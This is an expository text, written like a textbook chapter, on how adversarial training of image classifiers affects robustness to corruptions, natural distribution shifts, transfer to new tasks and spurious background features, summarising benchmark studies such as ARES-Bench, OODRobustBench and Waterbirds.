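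## Image corruptions and natural distribution shifts

A deployed classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, because cameras, weather and subjects change. Adversarial training may change its accuracy on these images even when no attacker has perturbed them. The robustness that adversarial training provides on the original test set may or may not carry over to shifted images that an attacker perturbs.

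Corruption benchmarks contain existing test images that a program has damaged. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C include 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and loss of contrast, each at five levels of severity. Benchmarks for natural shifts use unaltered images from another source. ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set with new photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified. Two further benchmarks use neighbouring video frames that people see as almost identical.

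### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted images can be misleading by itself, because models that do well on the original test set usually do well on a shifted one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. Among the standard models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They therefore measure how far a model departs from this trend, which they call its effective robustness:

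$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with original accuracy x, read off a line fitted to 78 standard models. A second measure, relative robustness, compares a model f′ with the version f trained without the method under test:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

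Suppose a standard model scores 90% on the original images and 76% on the shifted ones, and after adversarial training it scores 80% and 75%. Standard models with 80% original accuracy typically score 62% on the shifted images, so the adversarially trained model's effective robustness is 75 − 62 = 13 points. Its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1 point, so the standard model is better for anyone who cares only about shifted images. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

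### New photographs, video frames and renditions

Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training brought little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and most of the other natural shifts. A model's resistance to PGD, beyond what its clean accuracy predicted, had a correlation of only −0.05 with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

The video tests were an exception. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. These tests resemble an attack more than the other natural shifts do, because a model gets credit only if it classifies a frame and all its near neighbours correctly, so its score depends on the worst of several small changes. But the models had lost so much clean accuracy that the gain rarely helped. For ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first dataset and −0.7 on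 the second.

The result was better on ImageNet-R. One model trained against PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, the highest on this dataset among models without extra training data, and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

Few of the remaining methods did better on new photographs. Training on much larger datasets was the only one that helped on several natural shifts, and its best effective robustness on the new-photograph tests was about two points. More images of the same kind may not be enough, since when Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of its images, accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not.

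Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, reached a harsher verdict in their benchmark, ARES-Bench. It covers 55 ImageNet models, including standard and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. The adversarially trained versions below used a budget of 4/255. Each cell gives the standard model's score, then the adversarially trained model's:

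| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 83.8 → 77.1 | 83.4 → 76.8 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 73.7 → 64.9 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 61.6 → 60.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 → 2.6 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 11.4 → 8.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 → 40.3 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
| Sketches | 23.0 → 21.8 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 23.7 → 35.7 |
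| ImageNet-C score | 23.3 → 15.3 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 34.3 → 36.6 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, except on ImageNet-C, where they are 100 minus the model's error rate as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an early network. The ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on ImageNet-A because the images in that dataset were chosen for being misclassified by a ResNet-50.

Adversarial training improved performance on renditions and, in three of the four architectures, on sketches. It hurt performance on new photographs, on most corruptions and on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. Liu and colleagues infer that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Shape carries over from photographs to drawings but doesn't help a network recognise an object from an unusual angle.

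With adversarial training, ViT-B, a vision transformer, lost little accuracy on photographs and gained accuracy on corrupted images. Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers start with fewer built-in assumptions about images, so adversarial examples are useful data augmentation for them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Liu and colleagues took most of the standard models from other sources and trained the robust ViT-B themselves, with several extra forms of augmentation and regularisation.

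Their conclusion that adversarial training reduces robustness to natural shifts is a statement about relative robustness. Three rows from their results show how different effective robustness can look:

| Model | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, standard | 72.2 | 59.7 | 27.6 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 72.4 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 24.4 |
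| ResNet-152, standard | 78.2 | 66.9 | 40.5 | 30.7 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-152 has the same clean accuracy as the standard VGG-19, an older network. The two are also equally accurate on ImageNetV2, but the adversarially trained network is far more accurate on renditions and corrupted images. Compared with a standard ResNet-152, it is more accurate only on renditions. Adversarial training therefore seems to help on corrupted images, but by less than the loss of clean accuracy hurts. If that loss were smaller, there might be a net gain.

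### Why noise and fog have opposite effects

Averages over all corruptions hide large differences between them. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training improves accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur, but on the most severe loss of contrast it lowers accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency.

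An image is a sum of wave patterns, with gradual changes in brightness at low frequencies and fine detail at high frequencies. Random noise adds much more high-frequency content than natural images have, and blur removes high frequencies. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change low frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and depend on the coarse patterns that fog and contrast loss disturb.

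Standard networks can gain accuracy by using fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on images containing only high frequencies, which looked nearly blank, and accuracy still exceeded 50%. An attacker can easily overwrite this kind of information, as with the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed ℓ2 size to CIFAR-10 images and varied its frequency. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better. They also found that filtering out high frequencies before images reached a network raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, as adversarial training does.

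Frequency only partly explains robustness to corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that matched the frequencies of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Matching the frequencies was evidently not enough, because real fog is not random.

The size of the perturbation budget may also matter when an image loses contrast. Suppose an edge differs from its surroundings by 40 of the 255 steps of brightness. Cutting the contrast to a fifth reduces that difference to 8 steps. A network trained to keep its answer under any change of 8 steps has learned not to depend on differences that small.

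AutoAugment, a set of image alterations such as rotations and colour changes that an algorithm selected to improve accuracy on clean images, improved results on nearly all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The losses on fog and contrast therefore come from adversarial training and similar methods, and are not an inevitable result of making a model resist noise.

### Smaller perturbation budgets

Most of the negative results on corruptions come from published models trained with budgets chosen to resist attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) tested different budgets on the same architecture. A ResNet-18 with standard training classified 74.6% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly. Adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%.

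The table compares this with other methods. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% / 74.6% | 86.6% / 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, best budget | 93.3% / 82.7% | 86.5% / 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, best budget | 93.6% / 83.4% | 86.3% / 48.4% |
| Random noise on half the images | 93.2% / 85.0% | 83.8% / 55.2% |
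| AugMix | 95.0% / 86.6% | 86.7% / 52.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a small perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and raises accuracy on corrupted images by eight or nine. On ImageNet-100, it makes almost no difference. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, does better on both datasets and doesn't require generating adversarial examples. The noise result overstates robustness because the test includes the same type of noise used in training.

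Kireev and colleagues also designed a version of adversarial training that perturbs a network's internal features. Adding it to a stronger form of AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 59.3% to 61.1% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, so adversarial training can still help when combined with augmentation.

Such small perturbations help even though the ℓ2 budget was 0.1 and typical corruptions change an image by at least ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the decision boundary away from an image in the worst direction also pushes it away in most other directions. Training only on images with random noise does not have this effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves nearly every CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 2.8, so the network learns to classify images at that distance and can do worse on those closer to the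 original. In their experiment, a network trained only on noisy images had a higher loss on clean images than on noisy ones. Leaving half the training images clean fixed this and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Controlled experiments and comparisons of published models agree on several points. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training still lowered accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions, even at small budgets, and it helped only slightly, if at all, on ImageNet's corruptions. The two kinds of evidence disagree on CIFAR-10, where published comparisons had led many researchers to conclude that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions. The budget explains most of that disagreement but not all of it, because Kireev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a wider network trained at the usual budget did improve on CIFAR-10-C.

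### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often reuse an ImageNet model for another task. They either train only a new final layer or fine-tune all the model's weights on the new data. A less accurate ImageNet model is usually a worse starting point, so adversarially trained models should be at a disadvantage.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust models transferred better than standard ones on most of 12 image datasets. With fixed features, robust models averaged 73.6% accuracy and standard ones 68.5%. The largest differences were on CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 81.3%) and CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 60.1%). With full fine-tuning, robust models averaged 87.3% and standard ones 86.6%, and the robust models were ahead or about level on every dataset.

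Among models trained at the same ℓ2 budget of 3, those with higher clean accuracy on ImageNet still did better on CIFAR-10. But robustness could make up for much lower ImageNet accuracy. One architecture scored 61.0% on ImageNet after standard training and 41.0% after adversarial training, yet after transfer to CIFAR-10 the robust version scored slightly higher, at 96.0% against 95.6%.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around a tenth of that for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues attribute this gap to the amount of detail each task requires. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size spreads every difference over many pixels, so a small perturbation cannot erase it. Telling apart species of birds or models of aircraft depends on finer differences that training with a large budget makes the network ignore. When they shrank the images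 in the other datasets to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged them again, the budget affected all the datasets in much the same way.

A model can gain accuracy on a new task without keeping its robustness. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that models made robust on ImageNet lost that robustness when fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. For finding and outlining objects in images, a standard Swin transformer kept more robustness than convolutional networks trained to resist ImageNet's corruptions.

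Robustness to attack and accuracy under shift also change differently as a standard model is fine-tuned. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, repeatedly tested vision transformers during fine-tuning. On a dataset of 256 object types, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose to about 25% after 400 updates and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. On a dataset that mixes photographs, sketches and other styles, accuracy on unfamiliar styles showed no such decline and closely followed ordinary accuracy.

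### Bird songs in the field

Adversarial training improved accuracy under a strong natural shift in one study of sound recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focus on a single bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, where several species may sing at once over background noise. The networks receive each recording as an image of sound energy by time and pitch, and the attacker perturbs this image.

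The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if a network ranks every recording that contains a species above every recording that doesn't. Adversarial training raised the average score over seven test locations from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares sounds with learned examples. The second network's score rose most at the noisiest location, from 0.25 to 0.32, and didn't rise at the easiest, where it was already 0.68.

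Gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training data. The rank correlation was 0.43 for this method and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal features. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.79 with only seven locations.

The perturbed inputs may not account for the whole gain, because Heinrich and colleagues combined TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which can improve generalisation by itself. On the recordings they used to choose the budget, a budget of 0.001 produced about two-thirds of the gain at 0.1. The final networks, trained at 0.1, also lost most of their performance under a PGD attack of half that size. The method therefore seems to have worked more as regularisation than as a defence, much as small budgets did on CIFAR-10-C.

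### Does robustness to attack survive a shift?

All the accuracies on shifted data so far were measured without an attacker. To measure robustness under shift, researchers take a corrupted or newly collected image and attack it within the usual budget. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this on the largest scale in *OODRobustBench*, with 706 models, of which they took 187 from earlier work and trained the rest. They used 23 dataset shifts, comprising the 15 corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

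It also includes six attacks that the models did not meet in training, applied to unshifted images. Two of these have a different norm or a larger budget. The others warp the image, alter its colours or limit the change by a measure of how similar two images look. The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

| Models trained on | Shifted data, usual attack | Original data, unseen attacks |
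|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

Averaging the two columns gives overall losses of 18, 31 and 24 points. Part of the loss under unseen attacks is unavoidable because some of them are stronger than the attacks used in training. For example, the ℓ2 models were trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, but one of their test attacks can change every colour value by 8/255, an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.7.

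Lower clean accuracy also explains part of the loss in robust accuracy on shifted data. Under the benchmark's dataset shifts, the large network trained on generated images in 2023 falls from 93.2% to 76.0% in clean accuracy and from 70.7% to 44.4% in robust accuracy. If it still resisted attacks on the same share of correctly classified images, its robust accuracy would be about 58%. So roughly half of the 26-point loss comes from new mistakes on unattacked images, and the other half from correct answers that attacks can now overturn more easily.

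Li and colleagues report that distribution shift lowers robust accuracy most in the most robust models, and warn of diminishing returns. These models do lose more percentage points, but their proportional loss can be smaller. The least robust network in the main table, trained with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, falls 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%, and so keeps 58% of its robust accuracy, while the 2023 network keeps 63%.

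### A linear trend and its ceiling

Robust accuracy on the original test set predicts robust accuracy on shifted data well. For most dataset shifts, a straight line explains over 90% of the variation between models. Clean accuracy was already known to follow such a trend, but robustness might not have, because it often moves in the opposite direction from clean accuracy. RobustBench had reported a similar trend earlier, for 39 models and three shifts, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

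Li and colleagues extend each line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original data. For ImageNet, the predicted robust accuracy on shifted images is only 43%. For CIFAR-10, it is 66% with ℓ∞ models and 71% with ℓ2 models. As a rough check for CIFAR-10, a line through the two networks just described rises by 0.7 points for each point of original robust accuracy and reaches 65% when original robust accuracy is 100%. Under fog on ImageNet, ten more points of original robust accuracy add only about one point of robust accuracy on the foggy images.

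These ceilings are extrapolated from current methods, and a new method might not follow the same trend. No existing ImageNet model is close to 100% robust accuracy. The trend is also weakest for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and renditions of CIFAR-10's classes, and it weakens further when the poorer models are left out.

Whether robustness carries over to unseen attacks depends on the type of attack. Robustness at one ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget predicts robustness at another, as well as robustness to colour changes. For ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, it does not predict robustness to warped images or to one of the attacks based on visual similarity.

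### Models that leave the trend

Helper-based adversarial training, which is designed to keep the decision boundary from moving far beyond the budget, falls far below the line under noise. The benchmark's wide network trained this way had 60.9% robust accuracy on the original images. Gaussian noise cut this by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. Two other kinds of noise cut it by 43 and 38 points, compared with averages of 12 and 8. The network ranks 22nd on the original data and 57th under shift. The method may fail because noise changes images by much more than the budget. Models trained with some strong forms of data augmentation, including AutoAugment, showed a similar but smaller drop.

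Other methods do better than the trend predicts, mostly against unseen attacks. Adaptive smoothing, the mixture of a standard and a robust network described earlier, scored 46.7% against these attacks, compared with 35.8% for the 2023 network. On shifted data it scored 43.3%, slightly below the 2023 network's 44.4%. Its score against unseen attacks may overstate its robustness, because mixtures are hard to attack.

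Variation regularisation penalises large differences between a network's internal features for two perturbed copies of an image. It also beat the trend on shifted data, but only by 1.7 points. Extra training images, real or generated, and larger networks raised robust accuracy under shift and lifted it somewhat above the trend.

Methods designed for corruptions give almost no protection against attack. Li and colleagues tested two of the best networks from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, one of them by Kireev and colleagues. Across the CIFAR-10 shifts, these networks classified 83.5% and 80.3% of unattacked images correctly, well above the 64.6% of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under attack at 8/255, the ResNet-18 classified 30.2% of the shifted images correctly, while the other two classified 0.5% and 0% correctly.

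## Spurious features and minority groups in the data

Some distribution shifts change which things appear together in an image without changing the image quality. A classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass. It then makes mistakes on cows on a beach, even in sharp, unperturbed photographs. The cow's body is a core feature, which determines the label, while grass is a spurious feature, which only correlates with the label in the training data.

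### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying this problem. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of places, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives the make-up of the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 73% | 4% |
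| Waterbird | 1% | 22% |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images, which are the majority group. The other 5% are the minority group. The rarest of these are waterbirds on land, with 56 training images according to *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025).

A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but get the whole minority group wrong. It would score 50% on the test set, which contains equal numbers of matching and mismatching images. A classifier that ignored the background and recognised 90% of the birds would do far better on the test set but worse on data with the original mix. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) defines as accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model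 handles worst.

The spurious feature can also be a protected attribute. In a common hair-colour task built from CelebA, blond men make up only 1% of the training images, so a network can learn to use being male as a predictor of non-blond hair.

### Why an attacker can make a spurious feature useful

Adversarial training removes a model's reliance on features that a small perturbation can overwrite, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but a small perturbation cannot overwrite a lake behind a bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on spurious features.

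They analyse linear regression, where the model predicts a number y as a weighted sum θ·x of the features. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by θ·δ. If the attacker's limit is ε in the ℓp norm, the largest possible change is ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The attacker always pushes the prediction away from the truth, so the worst squared error on an example is

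$$\big(|y-\theta\cdot x| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Adversarial training can therefore lower its loss either by making predictions more accurate or by reducing the dual norm of the weights.

Suppose that y equals a core feature, and that the training data also contain a spurious feature that is an exact copy of it. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (½, ½), which use both equally, give identical predictions on clean data. If the copy is three times larger in scale, the weights (0, ⅓), which use only the copy, also give those predictions. The attacker's effect on the prediction differs:

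| Attacker's limit | Dual norm | Core only (1, 0) | Equal split (½, ½) | Larger copy only (0, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight | ε | 0.5ε | 0.33ε |
| ℓ2 | length of θ | ε | 0.71ε | 0.33ε |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights | ε | ε | 0.33ε |

An ℓ2 attacker has to divide a fixed total budget between the two features, so spreading the weight across them makes the model more robust. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once, so spreading the weight over features of the same scale doesn't improve robustness. Using the copy helps against an ℓ∞ attacker only if the copy is larger than the core feature, because the model then needs less weight to make the same prediction. If the copy is a third as large as the core feature, the best weights on the core feature and the copy are (0.9, 0.3) against an ℓ2 attacker and (1, 0) against an ℓ∞ attacker.

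If the copy becomes independent of the core feature but keeps its scale, the mean squared error of the equally split model rises to half the variance of y. The error of the model that uses only the larger copy rises to twice the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average.

When the copy is exact, standard training doesn't favour either feature, but the effect also occurs with a noisy copy. Suppose the copy is the core feature plus random noise half as large. With unlimited data, standard training ignores this copy. But among weights that add up to 1, the best against an ℓ2 attacker put 13% on the copy when ε is 0.5 standard deviations of the core feature, and 34% when ε is 1.

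Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features rose with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it rose only after they enlarged the spurious features. When they broke the correlations, performance always dropped more for models free to use all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

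Their theory assumes unlimited data and places the core and spurious features in separate parts of the input. This separation is fairly realistic for backgrounds but not for an object's own colour, which occupies the same pixels as its shape.

### Twenty robust networks and three tests

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty of the ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues released. These were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets.

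One test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The researchers compared it with ImageNet-C, where noise or blur corrupts the whole image but the object keeps its original background. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks, but the same ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. The researchers conclude that adversarial training does extra harm specifically when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

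ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and its makers cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In the other, it comes from an image chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the background gap. For Waterbirds, the corresponding figure is the difference in accuracy between the majority and minority groups. The table counts the robust networks whose gap was larger than that of the standard network with the same architecture:

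| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results are consistent, and the gaps tended to grow with the perturbation budget. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 by 9.7% and that of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget by 18.9%. The ℓ∞ result, five or six out of ten, is about what chance would produce if ℓ∞ training had no effect.

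Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with larger ℓ2 budgets were less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. With ℓ∞ training, this happened on a task with ten classes but not on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task. They suggest that background cues are weaker when many classes share similar backgrounds, so a small perturbation can overwrite them. That would fit their theory, but they did not measure how strong the cues were.

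### Lower clean accuracy and frozen features

Less accurate networks may depend more on backgrounds however they were trained. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work that found less reliance on backgrounds in more accurate models, and adversarial training made these networks much less accurate. These are the clean ImageNet accuracies of the ResNet-50s:

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy |
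|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.8% | 0 (standard) | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

Moayeri and colleagues used ratios to control for this on ObjectNet, but a ratio does not fully control for it. In the earlier example of effective robustness, standard models with 90% and 80% accuracy on the original images scored 76% and 62% on shifted ones, so the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.78 without any adversarial training. A fair test would compare the networks' effective robustness. ObjectNet also changes more than backgrounds, and Liu and colleagues attributed the losses there to unusual viewing angles.

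The ImageNet-C comparison covered noise, blur and digital damage such as compression, but left out the weather corruptions. These include fog, on which adversarially trained networks do especially badly, so the ratio might not have stayed constant if fog had been included.

Lower clean accuracy is a less likely explanation for the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, because networks in the same row of the table have similar clean accuracy. Even so, ℓ2 training widened the background gap almost every time, and ℓ∞ training did so only about half the time. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, one could compare the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.4% clean accuracy) with the standard ResNet-18 (69.8%), although those networks also differ in size.

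The Waterbirds result has a different weakness, which is that no network was adversarially trained on the biased data. Moayeri and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks' features, which preserves their robustness, and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, without an attacker. The experiment shows how well features from robust ImageNet networks separate birds from backgrounds. Salman and colleagues found that training with large budgets makes networks ignore the fine differences between bird species. If the features describe the bird poorly, the final layer will use the background more, even if adversarial training did not strengthen the background features.

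Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on wider ResNets and five other architectures, and the ℓ2 results held. For the wide network with the largest ℓ2 budget, the ImageNet-9 gap was 50% larger than after standard training. In some cases, however, ℓ∞ training made the gap smaller. They note that a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, but acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why reliance on a spurious feature would fall.

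### Spurious features can raise robust accuracy

A spurious feature that is hard to overwrite should also help a network under attack, as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images. They made most images in five classes redder and most in the other five greener, and gave a minority the opposite tint. They raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255, so an attack of that size cannot hide the tint.

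The networks were given standard training and tested on images with the same mix of tints. A more reliable tint raised accuracy, and the gain was up to four times larger under attack than on clean images. In a similar test on ImageNet-9, networks were fine-tuned on images with either matching or random backgrounds, and each was tested on the kind it had been fine-tuned on. In nearly every case, matching backgrounds raised accuracy more under attack than on clean images.

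Robust accuracy on an ordinary test set can therefore come partly from image backgrounds. A training method could raise this accuracy by making the model rely more on backgrounds, and the increase would count as progress on the usual benchmarks.

### Evidence that robust networks attend to the object

Other studies of photographs suggest the opposite. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs from STL-10, a ten-class dataset. They used six attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. Networks trained against PGD had a higher ratio of object to background attribution than standard networks according to five of the six methods. They note that this may contradict an earlier study by Moayeri and others,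 which reported no uncertainty estimates.

Attribution methods and tests that replace the background measure different things. Many attribution methods use gradients, so they show how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each pixel. Adversarial training suppresses these reactions, perhaps most of all to scattered background detail. The background's general colour or layout could still influence the output, and replacing the whole background would reveal that influence directly.

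The effect of adversarial training also depends on the type of spurious feature. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already reported the shift from texture to shape that Liu and colleagues inferred. Adversarial training may therefore help when the spurious feature is a texture, but it leaves cues such as a lake or a field intact.

Relying on backgrounds is not always harmful. Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Even for robust models, accuracy fell on many classes, while on others it barely changed or improved. For the classes where accuracy fell, the background is useful evidence as long as it keeps matching the object.

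The training method can also shift a network's attention towards backgrounds. Some methods use anti-adversaries, also called inverse adversarial examples, as confident targets for the attacked images. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained this way attended more to backgrounds than one with ordinary adversarial training. The paper's remedy subtracts the network's scores for the background alone from the target. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 62.6% to 65.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 40.2% to 41.7%. Luo and colleagues replaced the full subtraction with one that varies by image, to keep backgrounds that help. The ImageNet gains were measured on ordinary test images, whose backgrounds mostly match the object, so they don't show how the network would do on a minority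 group.

### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer an explanation for the cases that Moayeri and colleagues could not account for. The paper's data have two classes, +1 and −1, and two normally distributed features. The core feature always points to the correct class. The spurious feature does so with probability ζ, the strength of the bias. A feature's separability is high when its two clusters are far apart relative to their spread.

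Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change with the model, so they study a simpler procedure:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean data.
2. Perturb every training example against that classifier, once.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the perturbed examples.
4. Compare the two on clean test data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

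With a moderate bias, ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier more accurate on the balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities. With a strong bias, they improved accuracy only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy. The ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy in any setting.

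The bias matters because an ℓ∞ attacker moves every feature by ε towards the wrong class, which removes a larger share of the signal from features whose average signal is weaker. Examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong class lower its average signal. If its clusters lie at ±1.5 and it is right 70% of the time, its average signal is (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.5 = 0.6. If it is right 95% of the time, the average is (0.95 − 0.05) × 1.5 = 1.35.

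The table applies this to a linear discriminant, which weights each feature by its average signal divided by its variance within a class. The clusters have a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.2. The minority group consists of inputs whose spurious feature points to the wrong class.

| Bias ζ | Core clusters | Spurious clusters | Spurious weight relative to core, clean → perturbed | Minority accuracy, clean → perturbed |
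|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±1 | ±1.5 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 75.0% → 76.7% |
| 95% | ±1 | ±1.5 | 0.95 → 1.01 | 38.1% → 36.0% |
| 95% | ±2 | ±1.5 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 87.8% → 88.7% |

In the first row, the attacker removes a third of the spurious signal and a fifth of the core signal, so the classifier shifts towards the core feature. In the second row, the core feature has the weaker signal and loses the larger share. In the third row, the core feature is stronger, so the spurious feature loses the larger share even though the bias is still 95%.

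This result refines the theory of Moayeri and colleagues more than it contradicts it. In both analyses, training against an ℓ∞ attacker favours features too large for the attacker to overwrite. The new analysis adds that a spurious feature with many exceptions is weaker than its size suggests.

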